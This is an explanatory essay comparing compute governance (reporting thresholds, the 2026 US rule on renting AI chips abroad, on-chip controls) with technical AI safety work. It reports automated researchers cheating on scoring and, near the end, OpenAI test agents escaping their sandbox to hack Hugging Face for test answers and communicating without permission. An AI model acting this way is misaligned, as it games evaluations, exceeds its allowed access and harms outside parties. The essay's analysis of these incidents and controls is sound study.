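The form of the help also matters. Credits that buy only computing time are compute governance, while a grant that researchers can spend on anything is science policy. Anderljung asked why a government shouldn't just give researchers money and let them choose between computing, staff and data. He suggested that buying in bulk might be cheaper, and that universities often make it hard to buy computing. On the other side, academics earn recognition through citations, and another postdoctoral researcher might produce more of those than a cluster would. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues from the four properties that, because chips are so easy to meter and withhold, private control is the normal outcome, and that this makes a shared pool both more necessary and harder to sustain.

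Some compute thresholds trigger a report but bar no one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any cluster in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, provided its connections were fast enough. That is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of its peak, a cluster of exactly this size would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

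The narrow definition excludes these duties because nobody lost or gained access to compute through them. Whether the broad definition includes them depends on what each duty covers. A report on a cluster shows who has compute, where and how much. The rule on models uses the amount of compute mainly to pick out which models need attention. A law that requires a special driving test for lorries above 7.5 tonnes uses weight in the same way, and nobody would call it weight governance. Sastry and colleagues list the order's reporting rules among their examples of compute governance, but in a footnote they separate governing hardware from using training compute as a criterion for regulating models. The sensible dividing line is whether people have to disclose or prove how they used their compute. A law that only requires a warning label on models above a certain size would fall outside the definition,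 because it uses compute only as a threshold.

Under the narrow definition, an export control with a purely military aim seems to count as compute governance, because a government that refuses to sell chips to a rival is controlling access, whatever its reasons. Under the broad definition, it counts only if its aim concerns AI. Heim explains in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine than to those in an AI data centre. Calculating a missile's trajectory, however, may take a supercomputer, with chips more like the controlled ones. Withholding data-centre chips so that a rival's army can't train AI is compute governance, since Heim and colleagues count geopolitical competition among its goals. If the government is worried only about missile trajectories, the same restriction is ordinary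 arms control. Sastry and colleagues likewise set aside US controls on radiation-hardened chips, because those controls exist for reasons other than AI.

The aim also matters when a grid operator stops connecting new data centres because the local network can't carry the load. This isn't compute governance, because the operator would treat a steelworks with the same demand in the same way. The halt might still limit AI compute in the region more than any law on AI, so forecasts of AI progress should take it into account. If a government kept the halt in force after the shortage ended, in order to slow AI down, the same measure would become compute governance. The narrow definition misses this difference because it leaves out purpose. Read literally, it covers the operator even during the shortage, since the operator is controlling access to computational resources.

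AI developers also have to divide their chips between running products, training the next model and safety research. These decisions concern compute and may aim at safer AI, so whether they count as compute governance depends on whether a company can govern itself. They don't count if governance is something outsiders do to companies. Sastry and colleagues would count them, because they use "policymaker" for anyone with the authority to change norms, policies or specific behaviour, including decision-makers at AI companies. Dafoe's account of AI governance also supports including them. But the term needs some limit, or it would cover every routine decision about chips. Moving a thousand chips to a product that is selling well is ordinary management, whereas a standing rule that reserves a tenth of the company's chips for safety research is governance. Managers adopt such a rule to shape what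 the company builds, and it still applies when a product team wants the chips.

Finally, suppose a developer finds a customer using its model to write malicious code and closes the account. This case falls outside both definitions because the developer is withholding its model, not compute in general. Its chips no longer process the customer's requests, but the customer can still rent chips elsewhere and run an open-weight model. Anderljung and Carlier call this "API governance" and treat it as closely related to compute governance. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, also separates the two. It proposes limits on which queries people may run on a model, and at what scale, in addition to compute thresholds and export controls.

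Amazon's cloud business did withhold compute in early 2021, when it dropped the social network Parler after people had used it to organise the storming of the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month before it moved to another provider. Anderljung cites this as a precedent for cloud companies enforcing their terms of use. Amazon was controlling access to computational resources, but no AI policy was involved, so only a literal reading of the narrow definition would include this case.

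### A working definition

The broad definition is more useful, provided it specifies what is being governed and why. Compute governance then means deliberately acting on large-scale AI compute, or gathering information about it, to influence how people develop or use AI. A government, company or international body may act by supplying, allocating or denying compute. "Large-scale" excludes home computers and most of the world's chips. Sastry and colleagues explicitly exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from the term, and estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

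A drawback of this definition is that it does not mention safety, so a government that subsidises chips to win a race is practising compute governance just as much as one that keeps them from a reckless developer. Evidence that compute governance "works" may therefore show only that somebody got more chips, or that a rival got fewer. The aim can also be hard to establish, because governments often have several and may present one as another. A halt on grid connections could be a quiet attempt to slow AI, and an export control defended on safety grounds could be trade policy. When an argument depends on denying compute to somebody, "restricting access" is a more exact term than "compute governance".

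## How control over compute is exercised

Governments and companies can use compute to find out what AI developers are doing, to change who gets computing power, and to make developers follow rules. Sastry and colleagues call these capacities visibility, allocation and enforcement, and describe four possible mechanisms for each. They don't prescribe any of these mechanisms, and they differ widely on which, if any, would be desirable. By late 2026 some of the mechanisms had become law, while others existed only in bills or designs.

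### Visibility: compute thresholds in law

Visibility is the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. Analysts can improve it without any new law by using public information about compute to estimate what a developer or country is able to build. Governments could also make developers and cloud providers report the compute used for training, or set up an international register of AI chips. The most ambitious of these proposals is to monitor what chips are calculating without exposing the customer's data or code.

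Legislators have focused on the developers' duty to report. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as counted by the developer. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is under the threshold with 15 trillion training tokens and would cross it at about 24 trillion. But the Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a model may be over the threshold even if its published figure, which usually covers only the final training run, is below it.

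A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

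These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California set its threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The count again includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on it when releasing it, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks,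 and regularly send the Office summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The two laws look alike but produce different information. The European law requires developers to record the compute used in training in the technical documentation they keep for the authorities. California's SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers have duties, and those duties concern risks and incidents. By the working definition given earlier, the European law is therefore partly compute governance, while SB 53 mostly is not.

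Both laws also depend on developers to count their training compute honestly. Cloud providers could roughly check that count from the hours they bill. An H100 running at 40% of its peak, for example, needs about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues propose reports from cloud providers as well as developers, but neither law requires them. Such reports would still miss developers that own their chips, and would be hard to interpret if a customer divided its work among several providers. Even an accurate count is useful only to the extent that training compute predicts how dangerous a model is, which is disputed.

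### Allocation: the US rule on rented chips

Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems people build, when they build them, and who builds them. Sastry and colleagues suggest that policymakers could direct compute toward beneficial projects, redistribute it within or between countries, change the overall pace of AI progress, or pool it in a joint international "megaproject". A reporting duty, by contrast, does not change which chips a developer has.

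US export controls redistribute compute between countries by denying it to some. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. For several years Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to supply computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

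BIS addressed this in November 2026 with an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the rule took effect immediately, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. An interim final rule is binding while the agency collects comments, and the agency may revise it afterwards. The comment period for this rule runs until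 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from certain countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is the bureau's measure of a chip's power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips concerned. The countries are those under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

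### Following one shipment

Suppose a Malaysian company is building a data centre with 2,000 H100s and plans to rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer. Before shipping the chips, the supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The 1,000 chips for the Chinese developer total about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, so the supplier needs a licence. BIS decides on each application individually.

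The Malaysian company might refuse to say who its customers are. National Law Review treats such a refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule more strictly and says the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation. Under either reading, the supplier cannot defend itself by saying it never asked. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

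A data centre may also need to know who its customers' customers are, which cloud companies haven't usually had to ask. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule covers a customer with no Chinese owner if it rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company or to supply such a company with models.

If the Malaysian company planned to rent only 500 chips to the Chinese developer, it would be under the limit. The supplier would then have to warn the company that it would need permission to exceed the limit later. BIS treats such a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term from export law, even though the chips do not move. WilmerHale notes that the duty to get permission falls on whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and that US companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

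The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, so an operator can't escape the limit by dividing chips between two connected buildings. A digital link is enough to count as a connection. Unconnected sites seem to count separately, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of several independent sites and use them to answer users' questions or run small experiments. Training one large model across all the sites would require them to exchange results continually, which would probably make them linked.

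It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers from listed countries together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for "a" company, which suggests a limit for each customer. In WilmerHale's account, the limit covers the combined access of all such companies at a data centre. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together put the data centre's operator over the limit. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up access to be important subjects for comments.

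The rule exempts one use, "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. A data centre can provide computing power above the limit if customers use it only for these systems and the supplier files information with BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from listed countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

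The Malaysian company would face a further obstacle, because the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual customers are. BIS included these countries because it sees a higher risk that companies there will pass the chips on. Chips for a recipient with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month which chips it sent, how many, their TPP and who received them, so this allocation rule also gives the US government visibility. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

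### What 12 million TPP amounts to

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 at its 16-bit peak, this gives:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can hold at most 758 H100s and stay under the limit. The Vanguard USA cites a similar estimate from the news site TechCrunch of about 750 H100s or H200s. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory but the same TPP.

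Unlike the European and Californian thresholds, the limit applies to a rate of calculation, so how much a customer can calculate depends on how long it rents. At 40% of their peak, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The table compares them with a cluster of 10,000:

| Training compute | Time on 758 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (the 70-billion-parameter example) | 243 days | 18 days |
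| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 386 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 10.6 years | 293 days |

A company that stayed within the limit at one site would need more than a year to train a model at the EU threshold, and training one at California's would be impractical. But it could still train useful models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That cluster would have been 2.7 times the limit, and the training took about two months. On 758 chips, which would have been within the limit, it would have taken about five months.

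The limit is therefore far below what a rule aimed only at the largest training runs would need. It also covers inference. At the same rate, 758 H100s could produce about 185 million 1,000-token answers a day from the 70-billion-parameter model, so a company that had never trained a model could exceed the limit by running a popular chatbot. The rule seems to target any substantial use of generative AI chips by companies from the listed countries. It doesn't distinguish between careful and careless developers, though that doesn't settle whether safety is among the motives.

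Katten also stresses that a licence requirement is not a ban. In January 2026 BIS had agreed to consider licences for selling China chips with a TPP below 21,000, which include the H200. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy, with a licence, the same kind of chip that it needs a licence to rent in Malaysia.

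### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also abolished most of a much broader plan, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to manage the spread of AI chips around the world. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it combined a worldwide licence requirement with tiers of countries, 18 of them in the most favoured tier, and limited how many chips could go to certain countries. It also controlled exports of the trained parameters, or "weights", of the most advanced unpublished models.

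Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which industry and allied governments had protested against. For the next year and a half, the rule stayed in the regulations without effect, and companies were unsure which of its provisions still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and a programme for approving trusted data centres. BIS kept its claim to jurisdiction over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, which it needs to regulate a data centre in Malaysia.

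WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* gives the earlier allowance as 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old allowance covered chips bought by recipients headquartered outside China and other embargoed countries, while the new limit covers computing power rented by companies headquartered in those countries. The new rule is stricter about Chinese customers but leaves most of the world outside its licence requirements.

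The Diffusion Rule covered both chips and model weights, while its replacement covers chips and related software and technology, but not weights. Ending the control on weights may matter more for safety than the change in the numbers, since a company that obtains a model's weights can skip the training run.

### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS had advised companies that providing computational capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it hasn't become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without that legislation.

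BIS maintains that some of these rentals were always illegal. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now reads those words to cover chips owned by someone else if a Chinese company has remote use of more than half of their computing power. It invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the claim as a surprise to everyone who had relied on the bureau's earlier position. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

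BIS's power to license chip shipments is well established, so the controls on suppliers seem fairly secure against legal challenge. The requirement that existing data centres get a licence to keep serving their customers is more open to challenge, because it can apply even when no new chips are shipped. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

### Allocation by giving

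Public compute funds allocate computing power by supplying chips instead of withholding them. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024. The British equivalent includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At the H100's rating, they total about 86 million TPP, seven times the limit in the US rule.

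Successful applicants typically receive chip-hours to use within a fixed period. An award of 10,000 H100-hours provides about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP at 40% of peak performance, roughly one seven-hundredth of the EU threshold. This is enough to study an existing model, adapt one, or train a small one, but not to compete with the leading companies. SB 53 also provides for a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if California's legislature funds it.

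A fund's managers can choose projects on merit, for example by reserving computing time for AI safety research. This is the closest existing practice to Sastry and colleagues' idea of directing compute toward beneficial projects. The US rule, by contrast, sorts customers mainly by nationality and exempts only one type of use. But a fund has much less power to stop anyone than an export licence requirement does, because a rejected applicant can still rent chips from a cloud company, while the licence requirement applies to every supplier of the controlled chips.

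### Enforcement: rules built into chips

Enforcement is the ability to make people comply with AI rules and standards. BIS enforces the November rule by conventional means, such as records, licences, penalties and blacklists. These work slowly, and an official in Washington can't easily tell who is using a chip in Johor. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss building some of the enforcement into the hardware. Their four proposals are limiting the connections between chips, restricting chips remotely, requiring several parties to approve risky training runs, and "digital norm enforcement", a looser category that covers upholding rules through computing itself.

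Of the on-chip ideas, location checks are the closest to being used. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the connection may be slow. The method also fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine.

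Much of the technology exists. The H100 can already prove its identity to a distant computer, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software to estimate its chips' location and that customers could choose to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), objecting to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Its members would bear the costs and might lose foreign customers, but its point about testing is fair for any feature that has to resist a determined owner. In mid-November 2026, The Korea Times still listed chip tracking among the proposals senators were considering.

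Location checks would help against smuggling but do little to enforce the new rule on renting. A chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the check whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. BIS would still need the operator's customer records, or a way for the chip to identify the person using it, which raises much greater privacy problems.

Limits on networking would restrict what people can do with chips, wherever the chips are. Each chip would be able to communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of others. A group of 256 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could still run most models for paying customers. The limit would therefore affect large training runs more than ordinary use. Developers could weaken it by finding ways to train with less communication between groups, and it would not affect chips already sold.

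The United States has tried a cruder version. Its 2022 export controls covered chips only if they exceeded limits on both calculating speed and connection speed. Nvidia responded with models for China that calculated as fast as before but had slower connections, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from its criteria, which brought these chips under control. This experience is evidence against relying on slower connections, but weaker evidence against a fixed group, because H800s could still work together in very large numbers.

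Remote enforcement would let a regulator or manufacturer restrict a chip after it is sold. In one common design, the chip needs a digital licence that expires after a set time or amount of computing, and the chip slows down or stops if nobody renews the licence. Phone makers already lock stolen phones in a similar way. No government requires AI chips to have this kind of off switch. Many buyers would hesitate to run a hospital system or a bank on hardware that a foreign government could turn off, and an attacker who gained control of the switch could disable many data centres at once.

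Requiring several parties to approve large training runs would spread control over compute. The chips in a large cluster would start a run only after receiving digital signatures from, say, the developer, the cloud provider and a regulator, or from any three of five governments. The cryptography for shared approval is well established, but the chips would also have to identify which jobs need approval. A developer could avoid the requirement by dividing a large run into smaller jobs or describing it as something harmless, unless the hardware could track work across thousands of chips. Somebody would also have to choose the key holders and decide what happens when they disagree. This is still a design, and no law requires it for AI training.

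## What technical AI safety is and how it differs

Technical AI safety is the work of making AI systems behave safely and checking whether they do. Checking is part of the definition because a developer may believe it has fixed a fault when the model has only stopped showing it in tests. In contrast, one compute governance mechanism, a chip that waits for several signatures before it starts a training run, has no influence on how the finished model behaves.

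An AI system includes both a model and the software around it, so technical AI safety also covers work on the filters, monitors and limits on which tools the model may use. It doesn't include work that only makes a model more capable. Some work makes a model both safer and more capable, such as getting it to invent fewer facts.

### The main kinds of work

Training for intended behaviour, often called alignment, mostly happens in post-training. Alignment is difficult because training rewards whatever the grader can measure. A model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter them, and one rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat, which researchers call "reward hacking".

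Interpretability is the study of a model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept or a tendency. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model's refusals depend largely on a single such pattern. Engineers can strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. The refusal finding therefore also helps people remove refusals from an open-weight model.

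Evaluation means testing what a system can do and how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In an audit, testers or another AI system put the model in difficult situations over several exchanges and try to provoke bad behaviour. Benchmarks and audits show only how the model acts in the situations somebody thought to try. Researchers in a related field, AI control, assume that a model may be working against its developer and design monitoring to catch it.

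### An experiment with automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that drew on all of these and had AI do most of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open-weight models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, reward hacking, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

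For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. All five could read each other's results. A monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

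Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by neglecting one. The scoring program also disqualified a method if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

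Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced bad behaviour in almost all the audits.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours.

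Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the humans couldn't. The agents' reported result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. The size of their lead also depends heavily on the measure. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%, but the best automated method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues conclude only that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, which seems right.

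The agents could improve only what they could measure. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, but a failure that nobody has noticed would not. The study's blog version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower wording is more accurate. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

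In a further test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It used about 2,400 training examples, while some published training procedures use hundreds of thousands. But the same auditing tool supplied both the target and the final score, so this result is weaker evidence about behaviour in new situations.

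Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or about 10²⁰ FLOP at 40% of peak performance. That is roughly 1/90,000 of the EU threshold, excluding the compute used to generate the methods with Claude.

### The two routes compared

| | Technical AI safety | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Models and the software around them | Chips, data centres and access to them |
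| Who acts | Researchers and engineers, many of them at AI companies | Governments, chip and cloud companies, and managers at AI companies |
| Whom it binds | Nobody, until a developer adopts it or a law requires it | Anyone who needs large-scale compute and falls under the rule |
| At what stage | During training, before release and in use | Mostly before and during training, sometimes in use |
| What counts as success | The system behaves as intended, including in situations nobody tested | People get, use or report compute as the rule requires |
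| What it cannot do | Make an unwilling developer use it | Make a model safe, or show that it is |

The two routes differ most in whom they bind. Anthropic published the code for its automated researchers, and any competitor may use or ignore it. A compute rule applies even to people who never agreed to it, such as a data centre operator in Malaysia who wants to rent chips to a Chinese company, but it does not constrain anyone who can do without the controlled chips.

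The two routes have different limits because of when they act. A government that refuses chips for a training run acts before the model exists, so it has to judge the developer or the size of the run instead of the model's behaviour. Engineers learn most about a model after they have trained it, but by then someone may have stolen it, or the company may already be running it internally.

Compute governance and technical AI safety also differ in how directly they measure safety. An export official can count the chips that a company didn't receive, but the count is little evidence that anyone is safer, since the company may have been harmless or may have found another supplier. An engineer measures an AI system's behaviour directly, but only in a sample of situations, so the system may still be dangerous in others.

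### A cheap safety method that one developer ignores

Suppose somebody publishes a method that reliably prevents AI systems from causing harm their developers didn't intend. It costs almost nothing, and nine in ten developers adopt it.

How much this helps depends on the harm. If the danger is many small accidents, such as faulty code, and the tenth developer has an average share of users, about nine-tenths of the harm disappears. A catastrophe that a single system could cause is different. Say there are ten developers, and each one without the method has an independent 5% chance of causing such a catastrophe in a given year. (The figures are invented.) If none of them uses the method, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

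1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With one developer left, the chance falls to 5% a year, which is a large improvement. But if that developer carries on for ten years, the total chance over that time is about 40%, the same as it was for a single year before.

The tenth developer is also unlikely to be typical. Competition doesn't explain the refusal very well, since the precaution takes so few resources that it would hardly affect anyone's chance of winning a race. The developer more likely doesn't believe in the danger, or wants the system to do something the method prevents. The method also doesn't help against intended harm, because a criminal group that adopts it gets a more reliable tool.

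Better engineering can't solve this problem, because the method already works. Somebody has to persuade or compel the tenth developer to use it, and controlling access to compute is one way to do that. Cloud companies could, for example, rent large clusters only to customers who use the method. But a liability law or a ban on selling untreated systems might work as well. The example therefore supports governance in general, and compute governance only if the developer needs many chips that somebody else can withhold.

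### An authority that can stop any training run

Now suppose an international authority can stop any large training run in the world, but nobody can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, even after training. Developers plan 100 runs, 10 of which would produce unsafe models.

If the authority stops half the runs at random, it prevents 5 unsafe models and 45 safe ones on average. It could instead choose which runs to stop by their size, or by the developer's nationality or reputation. Some of these criteria might be good guides, but the authority would have no way of finding out which. A criterion no better than chance would still prevent nine safe models for every unsafe one, on average.

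The authority could also stop all 100 runs. This would prevent every unsafe model, and it would be the right choice if one unsafe model did more harm than nine safe ones did good. So the power to stop training is useful even when nobody can tell which runs are unsafe. But unless someone uses the halt to develop a test for unsafe models, nobody will be able to say what has to change before training can resume.

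Even a mediocre test would help a lot. If it catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, the authority stops 8 unsafe models and 9 safe ones, or about one safe model for each unsafe one. Two unsafe models still get through.

Existing tests are somewhat useful but unreliable. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviours before release.

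### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a difficult test of hacking ability, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses in its products. Without being told to, they got out of their isolated test environment and attacked other systems, mainly to look for answers to the test.

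Controls on access to compute, such as export licences and the limit on rented chips, did not restrict OpenAI here because it is an American company that was running its own test on its own research infrastructure. California has since sued OpenAI, but the reported claims concern how it tested its models and what it told the public, not its right to the chips. The narrow definition of compute governance rests on the assumption that dangerous developers are those who shouldn't have large amounts of compute, but almost any government would have allowed OpenAI to have it.

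Much of the explanation of the incident is technical. OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents taking over one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task but continued with it, while others refused to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

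OpenAI also had protections it wasn't using. In tests after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software from its public product made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The company says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team over a day before the breach. It had studied the incident closely by then, so this may overstate what a monitor would have caught in July. Still, this resembles the developer who ignores a working method, except that one part of the company left out what another part had built.

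OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Deciding who must be told about a warning, and who can stop a test, is governance in Dafoe's sense.

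As part of its response, OpenAI paused some training of the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence that its safeguards worked. Under the working definition given earlier, this was compute governance, but OpenAI applied it to itself voluntarily and decided when the evidence was good enough. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also set the scope of outside scrutiny, asking the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although its own timeline covers 12 May to 19 July.

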